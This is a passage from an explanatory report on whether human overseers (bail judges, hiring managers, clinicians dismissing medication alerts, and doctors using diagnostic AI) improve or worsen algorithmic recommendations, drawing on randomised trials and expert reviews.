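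There is also evidence that judges respond to more than risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct barely changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some bail cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks this may be because a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for example, get less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm had recommended it. An override can therefore reflect the judge's exposure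 to criticism as much as their view of the defendant.

### Showing the advice at random

The Dane County trial of a risk-assessment tool instead randomised whether the judge saw the tool's scores and recommendation for each of 1,891 first arrests. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier paper on the trial, calls it the first real-world randomised trial of giving judges algorithmic risk scores.

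Random assignment gets around the problem of missing outcomes. Suppose 80% of arrestees would stay out of trouble if released on a signature, without cash bail. Random assignment makes this share about the same in both groups. In the group without advice, 60% of all arrestees are released this way and stay out of trouble, so the judge must have needlessly required cash bail from another 20% who would have done the same. In the group with advice, 63% are released and stay out of trouble, which leaves 17% with needless bail. The advice has therefore cut needless bail by three percentage points. We can calculate this reduction without knowing the 80% figure, because it is about the same in both groups and cancels out when we compare them. Releases that end badly can be observed directly, so the trial can measure the whole change in wrong decisions without knowing how many there were to begin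 with.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the automated recommendation made the judge agree with it more often, by 5.6 percentage points, but did not significantly change how accurate the judge's decisions were.

That result measures the value of the advice. Measuring the value of the overseer requires a comparison with the tool alone, but the tool didn't decide by itself in any group, so the researchers could only calculate limits. Of the judge's 232 overrides, 162 were releases against a recommendation of cash bail, so their outcomes are known. In the other 70, the judge imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release, so their outcomes are unknown. If, for example, 150 of the 162 released people committed no violent crime, the judge would have made 150 catches and 12 breaks, a net gain of 138. Even if all 70 unknown overrides were breaks, the judge would still be 68 decisions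 ahead. Limits of this kind can show whether the judge or the tool did better, but not by exactly how much.

Whether the judge or the tool decides better is clear only for certain weights on a needless cash bail. On violent crime, the judge working without advice did better than the tool alone if a needless cash bail counts for at least 0.35 of a violent crime. The case for the judge is weaker on missed court dates, where a needless cash bail must count for at least 1.63 missed dates. The tool was not clearly better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

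The same records can also test an algorithm that nobody used at the time, because its recommendations can be computed afterward. The researchers gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to decide. Like the tool, it would have imposed more needless bail than the judge did.

The design assumes that defendants did not know whether the judge had seen the score, because knowing might change their behaviour. It also assumes that one case does not affect the next. A judge who sees the scores in half the cases may learn to guess them in the other half, which would make the advice look less useful than it is. The researchers studied only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible.

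They also had to define a right decision by what the person would do if released on a signature. Requiring cash bail from someone who would offend after such a release counts as right, even if that person pays the bail and offends anyway. Some of the judge's catches may therefore have prevented nothing. The results cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues still used these interim data in the study *PNAS* published in September 2025.

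The Dane County judge did better than the tool, while nine out of ten judges in the other city did worse than the tool used there. The Dane County judge may have been one of the minority who can outperform a tool, or the Dane County tool may have been worse. But the two studies also measure different things. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in 35% of the cases where the judge saw its advice, and the judge imposed it in 26%. Most of the tool's extra errors were recommendations for unnecessary bail, so the judge may have outperformed it by setting a better threshold, without being any more able to tell risky people from safe ones. In the other study, Angelova and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing the judges and the tool at the same release rate. An overseer who corrects a badly set threshold does make a net contribution, but the court could get much the same benefit by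 adjusting the tool.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers have the same gap in their records, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have worked out. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The main measure of success was how long workers stayed, because the typical worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

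The test itself helped. The firms introduced it at different times in different places, and workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it, after allowing for differences between places and periods.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at how often each of 445 managers made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went without a job. They divided the number of exceptions by the most that the manager could have made with those applicants and vacancies. This exception rate averaged 22%. For each standard deviation increase in a manager's exception rate, new workers stayed about 6% less long. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something that the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired workers who stayed longer. Places with high exception rates also gained much less from introducing the test.

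Nobody assigned applicants to managers at random, so managers who made many exceptions may have had weaker applicants. The researchers compared managers in the same place with similar pools, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. They also had no record of job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely to happen.

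The study's most direct evidence of what would have happened without the override comes from applicants whom a manager passed over and hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed roughly 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could have been chance. But these applicants are not typical of everyone the managers turned down. They were still available and a manager eventually chose them, so they may have been better than the applicants who were never hired. That would make the original exceptions look worse than they were.

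Like judges, managers might have had other aims, such as hiring fast workers even if they would not stay long. Six of the firms had data on hourly output for a total of 62,427 workers. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, and the data were precise enough to rule out all but a very small advantage.

The Hoffman study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018, supports a narrower conclusion than the bail studies do. It shows that results were worse for managers who overruled the test more often. It does not show what would have happened if the firms had hired strictly by the test, and a few managers could have had good private information even though frequent overrides went with worse results on average.

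### Asking experts, rerunning events and planting errors

Courts and employers need statistical methods because the right answer depends on what would have happened under a different decision, which no one can observe. In other work, someone can find the right answer by reviewing the same material again, as when a second moderator rereads a deleted post or a panel of doctors re-examines a scan.

Hindsight is the main danger in such reviews. Suppose a doctor dismisses a drug warning and the patient has a bad reaction. A reviewer who knows about the reaction will tend to see the dismissal as careless, even if 99 out of 100 similar patients would have been fine. Knowing what the overseer decided can also sway the reviewer. In a blind review, the reviewer therefore sees only what the overseer could have known at the time, and not the decision or the outcome.

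Blinding doesn't make the experts right. With two options, if they misjudge a share *e* of the overrides at random, some catches will look like breaks and some breaks like catches:

measured (catches − breaks) = (1 − 2*e*) × true (catches − breaks)

An overseer with 40 catches and 10 breaks has a true net gain of 30. If the experts misjudge 10% of these overrides at random, their review will show a gain of about 24. Random mistakes make good and bad overseers look more alike. Shared mistakes are worse, because experts with the same training as the overseer may approve the same wrong overrides and make the overseer look better than they are. Having the experts work separately shows how often they disagree, but it cannot reveal an error they all make.

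Simulation suits systems whose next steps a computer can reproduce. Researchers use it to ask whether a self-driving car would have crashed if the driver had not taken over, and developers can replay an AI agent's run without the human's intervention. The software's behaviour is easier to reconstruct than the reactions of people nearby. If simulated pedestrians never jump out of the way, the simulation will turn harmless moments into crashes and overstate how many the driver prevented, while if they always jump in time, it will miss crashes that the driver did prevent.

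With seeded errors, researchers know the right answer because they created the mistake. A bank could add invented fraudulent payments to a clerk's queue and count how many the clerk catches and misses. To count how often the clerk wrongly blocks honest payments, the bank also needs payments that it knows are honest. If the planted frauds are cruder than real ones, the catch rate will be too high. If they are much more frequent, the clerk may become more suspicious and block more of everything. The test also needs a safeguard in case the overseer misses a planted error. For example, a hospital that plants a wrong dose has to be sure that someone will stop it before it reaches a patient.

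## Are clinicians right when they dismiss warnings from medical software?

Hospital software checks doctors' prescriptions, and expert review is the usual way to judge whether doctors were right to override its warnings. The software compares each order with the patient's record and shows a warning if the order breaks a rule in its database, which covers allergies, drug combinations, doses, age and kidney function. Dismissing a warning counts as a catch if it was a false alarm and as a break if it was correct.

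*Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) counts 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, or about 2,300 a day. Clinicians overrode 98% of them.

Many alerts are false because the software lacks a simple fact. In intensive care at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, staff dismissed 99 alerts about a recorded allergy to paracetamol. Only ten concerned an allergy to paracetamol alone. The others concerned a combination product, such as paracetamol with the opioid oxycodone, whose other ingredient may have caused the reaction. The software also warned about two blood thinners when a doctor was replacing one with the other, because it still counted the old one as active. In 2015 the hospital replaced its own carefully tuned software with a commercial product, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

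Constant false alarms can lead to *alert fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to warnings. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), clinicians get into the habit of dismissing warnings and then overlook the ones that could prevent harm. But *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that an override may also reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision.

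### How reviewers judge a dismissal

Five studies of older, rule-based systems had reviewers check samples of overrides against patients' records:

- Nanji, Seger and Slight (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, covered three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital.
- Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, examined warnings about dangerous drug combinations at an academic health centre from April 2016 to March 2017.
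- Researchers at Brigham and Women's followed 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units from July 2016 to April 2017.
- *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) sampled 496 overrides by the 62 primary care prescribers who overrode interaction alerts most often.
- *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) looked at 289 overrides of kidney warnings.

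Reviewers called an override "appropriate" if the doctor had a good reason to go ahead, whatever happened to the patient afterwards. In the intensive care study, two pharmacists separately applied written criteria for each type of alert. The criteria included whether the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, or was receiving it only for comfort at the end of life. The pharmacists agreed on 92% of cases.

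| Study | Type of alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanji and colleagues | Allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs | 73.3% | About 60%, including other alert types |
| Edrees and colleagues | Most severe interactions | 87.3% | 0.5% |
| Edrees and colleagues | Other high-priority interactions | 95.8% | 68.7% |
| Six intensive care units | Five types | 88.5% | 81.6% |
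| *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* | Interactions, primary care | About 60% | 68.2% |
| *Understanding physicians’ behavior* | Kidney function, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% |

The last column shows the override precision, assuming the reviewers were right. In four of the six rows it is above 50%, the break-even point if both kinds of error are equally bad. Even the primary care prescribers who overrode most often were above 50%.

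Edrees and colleagues also report that 45.4% of the overrides they reviewed were appropriate. This figure makes it seem that the doctors did more harm than good because the sample overrepresents the most severe alerts. It includes all 193 overrides of those alerts but only 371 of the other 15,125. If the 371 were typical, about 68% of all the overrides were appropriate.

How often clinicians are right to override an alert varies widely by the type of alert. Nanji and colleagues found that 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but only 26.4% for age-related alerts and 2.2% for kidney-related ones. The share for kidney-related alerts was higher in other settings. In the outpatient study, 29.4% of these overrides were appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped only briefly. In intensive care, reviewers approved a high share because half of the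 alerts concerned routine electrolytes such as potassium.

How many overrides are judged appropriate also depends on the reviewers' standards. Edrees and colleagues' most severe alerts covered drug pairs that experts had marked as "hard stops", which may explain why reviewers accepted only one of the 193 overrides. At another teaching hospital, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022). Pharmacists there who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

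### Judgement or habit?

Doctors who can tell good warnings from bad ones should dismiss a smaller share of the correct warnings than of the false ones. This is a better test than override precision, the share of dismissals that are right, because a doctor can score high on that without reading the warnings. If 98% of duplicate-drug alerts are false, a doctor who dismisses all of them will be right 98% of the time.

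By that test, the doctors in Edrees and colleagues' study did poorly. They dismissed 96% of the alerts that were usually safe to dismiss and 87% of the alerts that were almost never safe to dismiss.

Staff in the intensive care units overrode about 90% of all alerts but only 2.3% of those about drugs unsuitable for older patients, the lowest override rate in the study. Reviewers judged 85.7% of those overrides inappropriate, so override precision was very poor.

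*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) describes warnings for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of these warnings overall. They accepted 96% when the patient had no record of taking such painkillers, but 40% when the patient had taken them before. It is sensible to dismiss the warning if the patient had no trouble with the drug before, although some clinicians may simply have been renewing an old prescription.

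### Harm after a dismissal

The intensive care researchers also counted adverse drug events, meaning injuries from a drug, among patients who received a drug after a clinician overrode a warning about it. Separate reviewers decided whether an event had occurred, without knowing whether the override had been judged appropriate. There were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness, which suggests that the judgements of appropriateness reflected real danger to patients.

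However, the reviewers classed only four of the 56 events as definite and the other 52 as possible. Many were changes in the heart's electrical rhythm that raise the risk of a dangerous arrhythmia, not injuries that the patient felt. One patient had a cardiac arrest after a doctor dismissed a warning about combining trazodone with ritonavir, and died a few days later, but the patient already had the abnormal rhythm on admission and was taking another drug that may have contributed.

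These rates also imply that roughly three quarters of the events followed appropriate overrides, because there were so many more of those. A patient can come to harm even when the doctor was right to accept the risk. The reviewers found no resulting event for more than 80% of the inappropriate overrides. In Edrees and colleagues' study, the event rate among patients who got the drug was 9.4% after inappropriate overrides and 4.3% after appropriate ones.

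### Fewer or firmer warnings

Hospitals can make alerts harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) compares three levels of alert at one hospital. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1.0%. Firmer alerts change what doctors do even when the alerts are wrong, so they only help when false alarms are rare.

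The other approach is to show fewer alerts. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* describes a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, where doctors saw interaction warnings only for high-risk drug combinations. Patients received 12% fewer of those combinations. Sheba Medical Center in Israel used machine learning to pick out unusual prescriptions. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026), this produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules and more than eight times as many changes to prescriptions. Both results concern what doctors prescribed or patients received, so neither shows that fewer patients came to harm.

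### A language-model assistant in Kenya

Language models can comment on a whole consultation, not just a prescription, but few researchers have recorded how clinicians respond to newer AI tools. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI, overrode it or relied on it, and only two had specified safety outcomes in advance. The review's search ended in June 2025, before the results came out from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi.

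At Penda's clinics, most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and usually works without a doctor. In 2024 the clinics introduced an assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Clinicians clicked a button to get its advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 of these consultations.

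The panel found harmful advice in 115 consultations, and clinicians ignored it in 48 of them. Clinicians also ignored helpful advice in 362 consultations where their own plan carried a risk. If the panel's judgements were correct, the clinicians would have done better by following the assistant every time.

Clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This gap is less alarming than it looks, because when the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, they found that the assistant had mostly endorsed mistakes already in the clinicians' notes. Following that advice meant keeping the original plan, whereas following beneficial advice usually meant changing it.

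The next version ran automatically. A green mark meant no concern, a yellow mark offered advice, and a red alert appeared as a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who saw the alerts with colleagues who did not. For the second group, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording the warnings they would have received.

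At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. After managers coached the clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their peers, the rate fell to 20% among those who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with alerts. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and chose the reviewing physicians.

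An unresolved red alert did not always mean a mistake. Reviewers found no meaningful diagnostic error in 54% of visits where the last alert about a diagnosis was red, or would have been red in the shadow group. But the reviewers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pharmacists in the intensive care study, who had detailed criteria, scored 0.89.

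### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial, run in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of these cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

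The panel judged only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions to be justified. That figure covers all three responses, including full agreement, so it is not the share of dismissals that were right. Still, the panel approved at most 284 of the 805 decisions that departed from the advice, or 35%, and it approved that many only if it approved none of the 195 decisions to follow the advice fully.

Safe advice isn't always useful, though. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says the assistant's advice is seldom wrong but helpful only about half the time. She also credits the assistant with prompting her to listen to a baby's heart, which led to the diagnosis of a congenital defect.

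The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the assistant (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the data are compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm.

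The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions if one group has more patients in clinics where failure is common. In this invented example, the assistant reduces failures in both clinics:

| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

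The assistant's total looks worse only because most of its patients went to clinic A. Adjustment compares patients with and without the assistant within each clinic. The Kenyan trial also had an uneven split between the two groups within clinics, because the researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the assistant and 401 without, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 with and 585 without. The estimates favoured the assistant in 14 of the 16 clinics.

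That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The adjustment is also based on 196 failures among 103 clinicians, or about two each. The number of treatment failures was slightly higher with the assistant, and the 23% decrease that Michigan Public reports is the adjusted estimate.

### Why bad dismissals may not show up in patients' health

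The panel reviewed 2,000 consultations and found that clinicians who used the assistant were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But the panel graded written notes, and the assistant let clinicians copy its suggestions into them, so the notes may have improved more than the care did.

Most patients in primary care also recover even if the clinician makes a mistake. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 200 get a correct red alert, the clinician ignores 140 of them, and one in 100 of those patients gets worse as a result, which makes 1.4 treatment failures. If the total is 20 per 1,000, resolving every ignored alert would only lower the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.86%. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting such a difference would need about 150,000 patients in each group, and more than that if it accounted for patients of the same clinician tending to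 have similar results.

Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Two weeks of follow-up may also be too short for the effects of some errors to appear, such as missing high blood pressure.

Like the Dane County bail trial, this trial measures the value of the advice, so even a larger version would not show whether clinicians were right to dismiss it. Finding that out would require a third group of clinicians who had to act on every red alert, including the roughly 4% that the panel rated unsafe or inappropriate.

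## Do doctors improve or worsen the diagnoses of medical AI?

Doctors often diagnose better with AI than without it, but in several trials the AI alone did at least as well as doctors using it. Researchers can test whether doctors improve the AI's diagnoses by giving the same images or written cases to the AI alone and to doctors who use it. The AI's answers show what would have happened if the doctors had always followed its advice.

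### Photographs of the ear

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 7,335 photographs of eardrums from a hospital in Seoul. Three professors of ear medicine, five senior residents and five junior residents then looked at 100 other photographs and decided whether each patient had a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. They first did this without help. Three months later they diagnosed the same photographs again, in a different order and with the AI's answer on the screen.

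| | Right without the AI | Right with the AI | AI alone | Net contribution | Right when rejecting the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 95.0% | −5.3 points | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 95.0% | −1.2 points | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 95.0% | −8.4 points | 8 of 48 |

Every group of doctors diagnosed more accurately with the AI's help than without it, but less accurately than the AI alone. Copying the AI's answer every time would have given 1,235 correct diagnoses out of 1,300. With its help, the doctors gave 1,171, 64 fewer.

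The last column covers cases where the AI contradicted a doctor's earlier diagnosis and the doctor rejected its advice. Across all groups, doctors were right in 33 of these 104 cases, an override precision of 32%. In the 395 cases where they accepted the AI's advice instead, they were right 96% of the time.

The professors performed best of all the groups without the AI, but with it they fell behind the senior residents. They rejected 34% of the AI's advice that contradicted them, while the senior residents rejected 16%, and both groups were wrong in more than half of their rejections.

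Doctors also departed from the AI in 33 readings where their first diagnosis had been correct and matched the AI's. Three months later, they gave a wrong answer with the correct one on the screen. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary inconsistency of human readers, which is probably right. These readings still count as breaks, and they make up about a third of all the breaks that the study's figures imply.

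The AI was wrong about five photographs, which gave the 13 doctors 65 chances to correct it. They did so at least 33 times. But they also overturned about 8% of its correct answers, which were 19 times as common as its wrong ones. The share of mistakes they caught is much less certain than it would be with 65 different photographs, because all the mistakes came from the same five.

The way the researchers defined the right answer may also have favoured the AI. The same two specialists labelled every photograph used to train and test the AI, so it had learned to reproduce the judgements that the doctors were marked against. The researchers discarded any photograph on which the specialists disagreed, which probably removed many of the hard cases. They also left out completely healthy ears.

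The doctors always read the photographs without the AI first, so it is hard to tell how much the AI helped. They may have improved with practice or remembered some photographs. This matters less for the comparison with the AI alone, because practice would have raised the doctors' second scores. A bigger problem is that the doctors in the study had one still image and typically spent three seconds on it, while a doctor in a clinic can move the endoscope and ask about the patient's hearing.

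### Doctors who consult a language model

Language models can diagnose from a written description of a patient. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors who could use it scored 76%, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Doctors with only conventional resources, such as medical websites, scored 74%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and about a third of the doctors had never used generative AI. The trial still matters because it prompted researchers to ask whether doctors were using the model badly.

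Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested that explanation in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They used the same written cases and scoring system, but gave GPT-4 instructions that organised the exchange between doctor and model. In one group, the doctor answered first and the model then gave a second opinion. In the other, the model went first. The model could then set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, criticise each diagnosis and discuss the case before the doctor gave a final answer.

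Seventy US doctors each worked through up to six cases in an hour. Two physicians scored each answer without knowing its source, grading the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Doctors scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources.

The AI alone averaged 87%. The difference from the doctors' scores could be due to chance, especially as the AI's average is based on only 30 answers. The new arrangement may therefore have removed most of the loss seen in 2024, but it produced no measurable gain over the AI alone.

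When doctors answered before seeing the AI's opinion, the researchers could see how it changed their answers. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The advice helped overall, but it sometimes led doctors to replace a good answer with a worse one.

It was also hard to keep the two opinions separate. The researchers told the model to ignore the doctor's answer when forming its own, but it didn't always do so. In the 58 cases they examined, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. A second opinion that is influenced by the first is less likely to reveal mistakes in it.

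### Advice with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied what doctors do when a model is wrong. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the model's normal advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

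Although the doctors had been trained in AI, those given flawed AI advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given normal advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first choice of diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the doctors given normal advice.

These doctors were not necessarily poor overseers. If each planted error made the AI's leading diagnosis wrong, someone who always copied the AI would have got at most three of the six cases right, or 50%. The doctors' 76.1% would then be a large improvement on the AI's advice. If they did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, they named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors.

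The ear doctors caught a similar share of their AI's errors but still made the results worse, because the AI was wrong only 5% of the time, which left few errors to correct.

Qazi and colleagues' next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a way to direct doctors' attention to doubtful advice. Seventy-two doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The light was based on ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

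The three other models contributed to the gain by checking the advice before the doctor read it. The gain also combines cases where the advice was sound with cases where it was flawed, so the doctors may have caught more errors, rejected good advice less often, or both. To measure what the doctors added, researchers would have to compare them with software that acted on the traffic light automatically.

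### When doctor and AI make the same mistake

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the AI may have trusted it too much or reached that diagnosis independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to tell these two cases apart. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation but showed the doctor its suggestions in only some, chosen at random.

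When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if not. Most of the agreement therefore probably came from difficult cases that misled both the doctor and the assistant. The 17-point difference may reflect automation bias, but could also be due to chance.

Seeing the suggestions still helped overall. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the advice and 62.3% when they could not. The cases were deliberately difficult and the doctors could not look anything up, so the benefit in an ordinary clinic may be smaller. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

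The assistant could not have run these consultations by itself, because its only input was the doctor's questions and the patient's answers. A doctor who asks better questions improves the AI's diagnosis before it gives any advice that the doctor could override. Trials with written cases cannot measure the effect of these questions, because someone has already collected the facts.

### Radiologists and an uncertain AI

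An average can also hide cases where AI advice helps and others where it does harm. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw either an AI's estimate of the probability that a condition was present, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

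The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own closer to them, but did not become more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI had not seen, did help. It reduced the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the specialists' answer by 4%.

Showing radiologists the AI's estimate made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when the estimate was in the middle of the range. These two effects cancelled out. The estimate also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but it made radiologists less accurate if they had been confident, usually correctly, that the patient did not have the condition.

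Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula for how people combine two sources of evidence:

log-odds of the final estimate = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds of the radiologist's own estimate

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and the log-odds are their logarithm. Someone who combines the sources perfectly has a *b* and a *d* of 1, and counts only the evidence from the AI that their own reading doesn't already include. The researchers estimated a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

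A radiologist who gives good advice too little weight loses some of its benefit but still adjusts their estimate in the right direction, so the decision cannot be worse than it would be without the advice. The harm came from a second mistake: radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and the AI gives a particular patient a 30% probability of having it. That estimate may be above average because of a faint shadow that the radiologist has already examined and judged harmless. If so, it is no reason for more suspicion, and a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence counts the shadow twice. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, although correctly combining that figure with their own assessment would have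 lowered them.

This suggests dividing the cases between the radiologist and the AI. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help, but radiologists did better than the AI when it was uncertain. The researchers calculated who should check each X-ray for airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs), assuming a radiologist costs $10 per patient. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a missed case costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's estimate.

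The radiologists could therefore help on balance, but mainly in cases that the AI marked as uncertain. Better training might let them use its estimates well in more cases. A different AI might also help. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring points out that a slightly less accurate model can produce better joint decisions if it relies on information that the human doesn't have.

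The AI in this experiment was an academic model from 2019, so the exact division of cases would be different with current software. The specialists' average, which served as the right answer, may be wrong for some patients, but the main results held when the researchers defined the right answer in other ways. The radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally read the X-rays at the hospital, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain their poor performance.

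### The argument for AI without a doctor

In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors who use AI. They expect it to be ready for some medical work by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

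They argue that AI already outperforms doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. Once AI is better than doctors at a task, they say, a doctor who checks its work will usually make the result worse. They blame algorithm aversion, which they say is strongest among experts, and the loss of skill that can come from relying on AI.

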